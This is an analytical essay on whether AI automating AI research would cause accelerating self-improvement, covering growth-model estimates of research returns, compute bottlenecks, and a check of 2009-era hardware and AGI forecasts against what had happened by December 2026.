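A forecaster could make the claim fully checkable by predicting that, by the end of 2029, scores on a named index will rise at two or more companies for twelve months at at least twice their fastest yearly rate between 2022 and 2024. Over those twelve months, computing power must grow no faster than it did in that earlier period, the second six months must bring more progress than the first, and outside auditors must attribute most of the speed-up to AI research done by AI. If 2029 ends without such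 a year, the forecast is false. If the forecast depends on a condition such as a level of funding, the forecaster must also put a number on that condition and state whether the forecast is false or void if it isn't met. A prediction about world output would need its own number and deadline, because all these conditions for AI could be met while the economy grew at 3%.

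## Theory: does self-improvement speed up or fade?

When AI systems do AI research, better systems get more research done, but the easiest improvements also run out. Progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger and fades if the second is. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about which effect would be stronger, using examples from evolution and business. Economists have since expressed the question as an equation with a threshold between the two outcomes, and have tried to measure which side AI is on.

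### Yudkowsky on improving the improver

Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that farming, science and computers each made later discoveries easier, but the discoverers always had the same kind of brain. An AI could use its intelligence to get more hardware and better algorithms, which would give it more intelligence to use in the next round. He called the payoff "returns on cognitive reinvestment". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially without any such reinvestment, so he expected an AI's growth to be much steeper.

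He also thought steady growth was unlikely. In a 2008 passage quoted in the essay *Why AI may not foom*, he wrote that a process that feeds back into itself in this way should either die out quickly or "go FOOM". His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies away if it leads to less than one. Fermi's reactor reached a ratio of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because some neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same ratio, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

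Uranium provides no evidence about how much each round of AI self-improvement would add or how long each round would take, and Yudkowsky wrote that he did not intend to argue by analogy.

Yudkowsky drew his evidence from evolution. A human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and it doesn't take a thousand times as many genes to build as a chimpanzee's, yet people can make things far beyond any chimpanzee's ability. Natural selection also didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If intelligence became steeply harder to improve as it rose, the later step should have taken far longer. He concluded that evolution had not met diminishing returns in improving brains up to the human level.

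This counts against a barrier at or below human intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about software on a fixed computer. *Why AI may not foom* points out that evolution could change many things at once, including the number and density of neurons, and that cooking supplied the extra calories to run them, whereas an AI confined to its existing machines can change only its program. The essay adds that much of the gap between modern people and chimpanzees comes from education, since hunter-gatherers with similar brains built nothing like a computer. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper also has a section on a selection effect, which is that only a species that evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve.

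### Hanson on small innovations and leaks

Hanson cited Engelbart's team of toolmakers as a counterexample. Engelbart had the key ideas decades early, and Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that effective tools also require "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. A small group with one brilliant idea therefore has only a little of what it needs. Hanson could not recall any small team that had suddenly become powerful by improving its own tools.

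Hanson also asked what makes the winner of a technological race finish far ahead. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when early wins bring in resources for later ones. It shrinks when rivals can copy one another or need one another's products. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, whereas the pioneers of farming and industry gained much smaller leads over their rivals. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

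Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added one he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. *Why AI may not foom* casts doubt on a sudden takeoff but supports his view of Engelbart. Engelbart's inventions sped up only some steps of his team's work. If a programmer spends 5% of the working day looking through code, even a perfect tool for that task makes the programmer only about 5% faster.

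Hanson's two arguments apply to different parts of Yudkowsky's claim. Leaks make it less likely that one project will get far ahead of the others, but they would also let every project speed up together. The need for thousands of small insights explains why a small human team failed, but a company running a hundred thousand automated researchers could search for many of them at once. To show that progress itself will not speed up, Hanson needs a further premise, such as that each insight takes much more work to find than the last or that AI depends on inputs it cannot produce for itself.

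### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

In 2010 Chalmers set out Good's argument in steps. To keep the gains from shrinking, the argument needs a premise he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more capable than its designer, the fiftieth will be about 117 times as capable as the people who started the chain.

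Chalmers called diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to the thesis. He replied that small differences between designers seem to produce large differences between designs. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The comparison suggests that ability strongly affects who makes a breakthrough. But the thesis depends on each breakthrough needing no more extra ability than the last, which the comparison does not show.

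Even if the thesis is true, it does not imply an explosion by itself, because it does not specify how quickly improvement happens. *Why AI may not foom* treats it as compound growth, like a bank balance, which can grow quickly or slowly depending on the interest rate. The essay imagines an AI that matches the whole world's AI researchers in 2080, after eighty years of research. In its first year, the AI adds one more year of progress to those eighty, or a little over 1%. At that rate, its software takes more than fifty years to double. The example assumes that the AI only matches the existing researchers, and a company with enough chips might start with far more labour. But it shows that an AI as good as the people who built it could still improve slowly.

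The essay also gives a way to tell which kind of growth to expect. It ranks all possible improvements, best value first, and divides them into groups that each double the quality of the software. If each group takes twice as much work as the one before, a workforce that doubles with each group will finish them all at a steady pace. Growth speeds up if the work less than doubles and slows down if it more than doubles.

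### A growth model with a threshold

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrated the same rule with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough for the same computers to run two copies. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. If each takes three times as many, two copies need three months to write the next six papers, and four copies then need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress fades. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the second doubling takes a month and a half, the third takes less, and the number of copies in the formula reaches infinity eight months after the start.

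Economists write this as an equation, which they adapted from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones. Let A be the level of AI software. A doubles when the same computers can do twice as much useful research, whether because they run more copies of the AI or because each copy is better. Let R be research effort, and let A′ be the speed at which A rises. Then

A′ = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research effort speeds up progress. Doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If effort stays constant, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. The constant k sets the overall pace.

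Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Research effort is then proportional to A, because better software is the only source of extra labour. Replacing R with A, letting k absorb the constant of proportion and dividing both sides by A gives

A′/A = k × A^(λ−β)

The left side is the growth rate. Each time A doubles, the extra research multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. If λ equals β, these effects cancel and growth is exponential. Since β is positive, growth accelerates if r = λ/β exceeds 1 and slows if r is below 1.

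This ratio, r = λ/β, is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it before AI does the research. When software improves at a steady rate, R^λ grows as fast as A^β, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

Under the model, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the case where β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold.

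| r | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half the one before | 2.0 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter than the one before | 5.8 years |
| 1 | Always one year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 15% longer than the one before | 20.2 years |

The first row is the simple case of hyperbolic growth described earlier, which reaches infinity after two years. With r at 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about 7.7 years. Real software can't improve infinitely, so the model must fail before then. In the last row progress fades, yet the software still improves a thousandfold in twenty years. Eth and Davidson calculate that even with r at only 0.7, which is also a fade, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year if the first doubling takes a month.

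The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. In the first row λ is 2, so doubling the research workforce would quadruple the speed of progress. Most economists' versions limit λ to 1 or less. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, r is still 2, but ten doublings take 3.3 years.

### Estimates of r

The best data on r come from image recognition. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in the field. Comparing the two gave an r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The same approach gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems.

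Eth and Davidson argued that these figures are too low for modern AI because they leave out both the improvements developers make after the main training and most of the gains that make a system more capable, not just cheaper. Correcting either omission might as much as double r. Their best guess was that r is between about 1 and 4, before accounting for a fixed supply of chips.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) reached a lower figure, 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They started with the 1.4 for image recognition and doubled it, because more efficient training also makes it possible to train more capable models. They then raised r to about 4 to include improvements made after training. They lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale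 of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should get worse as software approaches its limits. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%.

Small changes to these guesses can move the answer to the threshold. The factor of 2 in the first step is a compromise between about 1.7, from experiments on small AI models, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. With 1.7 and the other steps unchanged, the final result is 1.0.

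Even an r of 1.2 can mean only mild acceleration. With Davidson and Houlden's median values for the payoff to labour (0.3) and for β (0.25), each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, and ten doublings take 8.6 times as long as the first. Their model also lowers r steadily to zero as software approaches a ceiling, so a run that starts at 1.2 accelerates for only the first sixth of the available doublings.

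They nevertheless gave a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in less than a year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years, without more chips. Much of the expected progress comes from a jump in speed at the start. They imagine AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Based partly on interviews with five AI researchers, they guess that this 900-fold increase in labour would make software progress about eight times as fast. They also assume that software has accounted for half of recent AI progress, so eight years of software progress in one year would count as four years of overall progress, even if r were exactly 1 and progress did not accelerate further.

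Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from counts of published papers and got central values above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. They had limited confidence in both the data and the model. A count of papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as the shortcut connections in today's language models, which owe much to work on images. Counting only effort inside AI companies leaves out academic research, and if academic effort grew more slowly than company effort, the true r is higher than the estimate.

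Their doubt about the model is harder to resolve with better data. Economists designed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply that effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation allows almost unlimited progress in five minutes if enough researchers start work at once, but real researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving groups of researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much each group discovers.

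### Whether thinking can replace experiments

If AI research cannot do without experiments and the number of chips stays fixed, extra thinking will eventually stop helping. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Here, σ is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. Enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the scarce input sets a limit that no amount of the other can remove. If σ is zero, the two are useful only in a fixed ratio, like left and right shoes.

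Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, showed how the threshold depends on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to exceed β, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by the weight of labour in research must exceed β, which is a stricter condition. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. They considered this implausible because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

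To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared wages and the price of computing power with how much of each input the companies used. Measuring computing power directly gave a σ of 2.58, which means thinking could easily replace computing power. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means thinking could hardly replace such experiments at all.

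The two results point in opposite directions because they use different prices for computation. One uses the price of a single calculation, which fell sharply relative to a researcher's wage. Companies bought so much more computation that the share of their spending that went on staff fell, as happens when one input can replace another. The other uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models, which rose relative to a researcher's wage because those models grew faster than computation became cheaper. When the price of an input rises, the same fall in the staff share happens if companies have to keep buying that input.

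The second estimate is the weaker of the two. Whitfill and Wu had one press report of how much OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, a third of what it spent on training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments is constant, and they warned that the result could be badly wrong for that reason. Using the ratio also puts training computation on both sides of the equation, so much of the almost perfect fit is automatic, and σ can be estimated only from changes in headcount.

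The first estimate is fragile too. Calculating the price of computing power differently lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the critical value of 1. And no company in the data had a ratio of labour to chips close to what full automation would bring.

Eth and Davidson expected automated researchers to find ways around a shortage of chips, such as removing bugs before an experiment started, stopping it as soon as the result was clear, and learning about large models from small ones. OpenAI had predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of any given size.

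But better software also increases the effective size of the largest models, so, as Whitfill and Wu point out, the number of experiments possible at that size stays the same. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson reports University of Chicago research finding that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and check. If this is true in general, researchers limited to small experiments will miss the most valuable improvements.

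Whether r is above 1 can depend on how much the estimate is reduced to account for a fixed supply of chips. Ho and Whitfill estimated that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of spending on AI research. In the intermediate case, where σ is 1, only the remaining third of research input can grow, so they divided their estimates of r by three, and all of them fell below 1. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller reduction for experiments, from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three at that step, their final figure would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

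A strict limit would still allow a large jump. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast, enough to fit two and a half years of progress at the old pace into one month. Progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find, so this would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense.

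### A 2026 model with two conditions

Another weakness of the simple growth model is its assumption that enough poor researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power).

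An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to do the rest, much as Engelbart's team did with its better tools. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour does not grow. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates.

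Tadepalli calculated a return on efficiency of 1.07 from estimates that efficiency had been rising about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The 2.5-fold figure combines four sources that differ widely. One uses the falling price of running freely downloadable models at a fixed score on a science test, and by itself would give a return of about 1.4. Another counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of computing power, and would give about 0.1.

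For capability, Tadepalli used time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributed just under half of that growth to software and assumed that METR's tests have the same mix of long and short tasks as AI research. Under that assumption, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The resulting return on capability was 3.45, well above the threshold but with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22.

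Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges of uncertainty. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. Efficiency had the lower return in 80%, and knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges.

The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu's objection still applies. Including experiments would make an explosion harder to reach unless thinking can replace them. But the model assumes little gain from AI that chooses research directions better than any person, and a larger gain might make an explosion easier to reach.

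The table compares the main estimates. The figures for Ho and Whitfill come from Tadepalli's list of published values, and dividing them by three follows Ho and Whitfill's own allowance for fixed chips. The ranges are not all the same kind of statistical range.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Allowance for limited experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1 to 4 | None |
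| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Reduced by a quarter |
| Ho and Whitfill, image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | None |
| The same, divided by three | 0.42 | 0.24 to 0.70 | Reduced by two-thirds |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | None |
| The same, divided by three | 0.63 | 0.36 to 1.07 | Reduced by two-thirds |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | None |

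The estimates share much of their data, so they don't independently confirm that the true value is near the threshold of 1. The central values fall clearly below 1 only after a large deduction for experiments. The same historical data can therefore reasonably lead someone to expect acceleration if they think clever researchers can manage with few experiments, or fading progress if they think new ideas need testing at full scale.

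### Why the model gives no date

The value of r can't be used to predict when an explosion would happen, because r is a ratio of two growth rates and contains no unit of time, and the simple growth model begins on the day AI takes over the research. Two people could agree that r is 1.2 and still disagree by decades about when that day will come, and about the pace afterwards. In the worked example, ten doublings take 5.8 years if the first takes a year, but less than six months if the first takes a month. In 2013 Yudkowsky listed the date of an explosion among the things people would like to know but probably can't. Theory can identify the conditions under which self-improvement would accelerate, but forecasting the year also requires evidence about when machines will be able to do the research.

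## The trend forecasts of 2009 checked against what happened

Theory gives no date, so most forecasters of the late 2000s based theirs on the growth of computer hardware. They reasoned that computing power grows exponentially, that it would therefore match the human brain's in a particular year, and that software able to use it would follow. Forecasters could measure hardware growth, but they had to estimate the brain's computing power, and in 2009 there was little evidence about how long the software would take.

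### From computing power to a date

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting from the retina, one of the best understood pieces of nervous tissue. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer must carry out a billion instructions a second to match a retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

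Moravec checked this estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue worked at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. The two figures agree if Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec called that plausible, but nobody had measured it. If Kasparov could apply only a three-hundredth, the same reasoning makes the brain ten times as powerful. Moravec also conceded that his estimate, which allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, was probably too low to simulate real neurons. It assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that his first estimate, from the 1970s, was a hundred times lower.

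Kurzweil used higher figures in *The Singularity Is Near*: 10^16 calculations per second for a machine that does what a brain does, and 10^19 for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce one particular person.

A tenfold error in the estimate equals 3.3 doublings of computing power. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. The table shows the delay at each rate.

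| If the brain needs | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.3 years later | 5.0 years later | 6.6 years later |
| 100 times as much (Kurzweil's 10^16 instead of Moravec's 10^14) | 6.6 years | 10.0 years | 13.3 years |
| 100,000 times as much (10^19 instead of 10^14) | 16.6 years | 24.9 years | 33.2 years |

Forecasters could therefore disagree widely about the brain and still name similar decades, but the delays stay short only while the doublings continue.

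Moravec based his claim that software would keep up with hardware on thirty years of robot vision. Programs could track a white line with a million instructions a second and follow a road with a hundred million. Programs for reading printed text had improved in the same way, from hand-built descriptions of letter shapes to systems that learned unusual typefaces from examples. He concluded that AI improves about as fast as researchers' computers do. However, his vision data stopped at 10^10 instructions a second, a ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain.

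Moravec predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's power in the 2020s, and on his own estimate of that power they do. In October 2022 Nvidia began selling the GeForce RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card that it rates at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOPS. Moravec counted instructions rather than floating-point operations, but his estimate is too rough for the difference to matter. The largest supercomputers had passed 10^14 FLOPS by 2005, and no human-level program appeared on them. Moravec had expected that too, because he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. He also allowed time for the software to be developed, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected machines with this much power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

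### Legg's assumptions

Legg's forecasts rested on several assumptions about hardware and science, most of which have now passed their dates.

| What Legg expected | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer at about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 | 4.4 × 10^17 in November 2020; above 10^18 in mid-2022 (64-bit numbers) | Close, under two years late |
| 10^20 FLOPS before 2030 | 2.2 × 10^18 (64-bit) | Almost certain to fail on this measure |
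| Petaflop desktops widely available by the early 2020s | Two top graphics cards in late 2022 gave 0.17 petaflops (32-bit) or 1.3 petaflops (8-bit) | Wrong in 32-bit, right in 8-bit |
| Reward learning in the brain well understood by 2020 | The main theory had strong support but remained in dispute | Partly right |
| Learned models able to fill the role of the cortex within ten years | Deep learning led the field by 2019, but there was no AGI for it to be part of | Right direction, too early |

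The numbers in brackets show precision. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant digits, a 32-bit number about seven and an 8-bit number barely one. Chips handle shorter numbers much faster, so the same machine can have several FLOPS ratings. The Top500 list of supercomputers uses the Linpack test, which solves a very large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. Legg's graph used Linpack scores.

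On that test Japan's Fugaku reached 442 petaflops in 2020, and Frontier, in Tennessee, passed an exaflop in 2022. Frontier was late for Legg's 2020 figure but in time for the exaflop machines of his Halloween scenario. Growth then slowed, and the record has only doubled since mid-2022. The leader in November 2026 was LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The record would have to rise forty-five-fold in three years to reach Legg's 10^20 before 2030. All 500 machines on the list together reach 19.57 exaflops, about a fifth of that figure, according to 翁's *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (2026).

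In 2024, five years before Legg's deadline, AI developers had roughly the computing power he predicted, if lower-precision arithmetic counts. That year Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at about 10^15 FLOPS in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, which gives the cluster a peak of about 10^20, though real programs get well below that. 翁 cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity equals more than 15 million H100s. The biggest AI machines are mostly missing from the Top500, where the best score on the mixed-precision test is still short of the forecast, at 16.7 exaflops by El Capitan in California (Открытые системы, *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500*, 2026). *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reports that AI data centres are absorbing new hardware while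 the list has its fewest new systems in 33 years.

Desktop computing, by contrast, grew more slowly than Legg forecast when measured in 32-bit arithmetic. He started from 10^13 FLOPS for a PC with two good graphics cards and needed a hundredfold rise, to a petaflop. Thirteen years later, two RTX 4090s gave about 1.65 × 10^14, a sixteenfold rise. At that pace, computing power doubles about every three years, and a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts the forecast by more than ten years. The same two cards exceed a petaflop in 8-bit arithmetic. That is a fair measure for running many neural networks, which tolerate low precision, but part of the gain since 2009 then comes from counting less precise calculations.

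Companies reached 10^20 by buying enormous numbers of chips. Legg had imagined many research groups having cheap machines, but the most important growth was at the few organisations that could spend billions.

His assumption about reward learning is harder to score because "a good understanding" has no threshold. Temporal difference learning did well as a theory of dopamine, the chemical most closely linked to reward signals. In 2020 researchers at DeepMind and Harvard extended the theory when they found that some dopamine cells in mice behave as if they make more optimistic predictions than others. In 2022 a group at the University of California, San Francisco reported mouse experiments that fitted a rival theory better. Legg was too hopeful in expecting neuroscientists to establish within a year or so which of three versions of the algorithm the brain uses. *State of Brain Emulation Report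 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that models of whole brains still largely leave out neuromodulation, which includes dopamine signalling.

Legg's general guess about the cortex held up better than the specific methods he named, which were deep belief networks and several related techniques. Researchers soon dropped most of them, but their replacements also consisted of layers of learned units. By 2019 such networks could recognise images, transcribe speech and write passable paragraphs. Nobody could test whether they filled the role of a cortex "within an AGI", because the other parts of the AGI did not exist.

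### The attempt to simulate a brain

Copying a brain into a computer would be the most direct test of whether hardware was the main obstacle. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, proposed doing so at the TEDGlobal conference in July 2009. "We can do it within 10 years," he told the audience, and he promised that a hologram would then talk to them. The Atlantic's *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) reported ten years later that he had not succeeded. By 2015, his Blue Brain Project had simulated 30,000 rat neurons, or 0.15% of a rat's brain.

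In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain, and Markram attacked the claim in an open letter, as Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* recounts. A supercomputer can simulate as many neurons as a cat has without reproducing what the cat's brain does, because that also depends on how the neurons behave and connect.

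In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project for a ten-year programme with a promised budget of €1 billion. The project received €607 million and involved about 500 scientists. In 2014 its leaders cut much of the research on cognition, 18 laboratories left, and scientists signed a letter of protest. The board replaced the leadership in 2015. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain.

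The Human Brain Project produced useful results for neuroscience, but not what Markram predicted in 2009. Its scientists mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions, built a model of part of the hippocampus with around 5 million neurons, and began a trial with 356 epilepsy patients to see whether personal brain models could guide surgery. The project also created EBRAINS, a shared set of data and simulation tools. An expert panel reached a strongly positive conclusion about the project for the European Commission, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, though EBRAINS has an obvious interest in that verdict.

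Markram blamed political resistance for slowing the work. There was resistance, but it cannot explain why nobody else succeeded. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have used large groups of graphics chips to run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, with simplified neurons. But researchers lack data. No method has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, spike by spike, even in a worm. The cost of mapping the connections has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent fish larvae, but at that price, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Researchers also cannot reliably work out what a neuron does from its wiring. Scientists now think a simulated human brain is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

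The failure weakens Kurzweil's argument more than Legg's, because of the two only Kurzweil relied on brain scanning to supply the software.

### How the dated forecasts turned out

The table scores the main forecasts about outcomes made between 2005 and 2011. Yudkowsky's foom is absent because he gave no date.

| Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel: a positive singularity after ten years of real effort | 2016 | Did not happen; condition never defined |
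| Markram: a simulated human brain | 2019 | Failed |
| Legg: an impressive "proto-AGI" | End of 2019 | About two and a half years late, and then without sound |
| Goertzel: powerful AGI, given concerted funding | 2020 | Did not happen; condition never defined |
| Legg: the Halloween scenario | Early 2020s | Did not happen |
| Legg: human-level AGI | Most likely 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 | Most likely year has passed; range still open |
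| Kurzweil: a machine passes a valid Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | By 2030 | Open |
| Goertzel: AGI by copying the brain | About 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Whether Goertzel's forecast failed depends on when real effort began. In December 2015 the founders of OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges for a laboratory devoted to advanced AI. If his ten years began then, they ended in December 2025 with no singularity, and the forecast failed. If real effort meant funding designs like his own, the ten years never began. The forecast therefore does not count as a success, but it is not clearly refuted either.

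Legg made the proto-AGI forecast at the end of 2011. He meant one system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had built programs that learned each of these abilities, but no one had combined them all in one system. DeepMind came close in May 2022 with Gato, a single network that chatted, described pictures, played video games and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but could not process sound. The forecast was good but narrowly missed, since the separate abilities existed on time and a system combining most of them followed fairly soon.

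Legg's most likely year for human-level AGI has passed, and his own company does not think it has been achieved. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, expected AGI in two to three years. This counts only slightly against Legg's forecast. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018 and 50% by 2028. A straight line between those figures gives 42% by the end of 2026, which leaves a 58% chance that there would be none by now. A sceptic who had put that chance at 95% did better, but gave the actual outcome only about 1.6 times as much probability as Legg did.

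In December 2025 Legg still gave even odds for 2028, but now for "minimal AGI", and he put full AGI three to six years after that. According to The Decoder, he proposed a test in which a system must pass all typical human cognitive tasks, and teams with full access to its workings must then fail to find a weak point after months of trying.

Legg's 2011 forecast alone does not justify keeping the same date for so long. It gave AGI a 38% chance of arriving before the end of 2025 and a 12% chance of arriving in the three years after that. If we had learned only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the chance for 2028 would be 12 in 62, or about 19%. Legg said 50%, so he must have seen progress that raised the odds considerably, or have been forecasting something easier than before. Probably both are true, since minimal AGI is a lower bar than his full AGI.

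His 2009 range could also still prove wrong. Even an arrival before the end of 2036 would not refute Shulman's objection that the range was too narrow, since an overly narrow range can still contain the right date by luck.

Whether a machine passes the Turing test by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, may depend on the test's rules. In a 2025 study at the University of California, San Diego, judges held five-minute written conversations with a person and a program at once, and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires a much harder test, in which three judges each interview every candidate for two hours.

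### Right reasons and other reasons

Moravec deserves the most credit for predicting how AI would be built. In 1998 he expected learning to matter more as computers grew more powerful, because programs would get too complicated for people to adjust by hand. He also expected large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to distil training data into compact programs that could be copied to many smaller machines. Companies now build AI in much this way, training a model once on a huge cluster and then running many copies. Legg was right about graphics cards, and for the reason he gave. He had read that they trained deep belief networks about a hundred times faster, and chips of this type became standard in deep learning.

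He was wrong that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore". Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A petaflop desktop running nonstop would take more than 600 years to perform that many. In the Halloween scenario, the desktop came before the supercomputer, but the leading companies needed supercomputers to find out what their programs could do.

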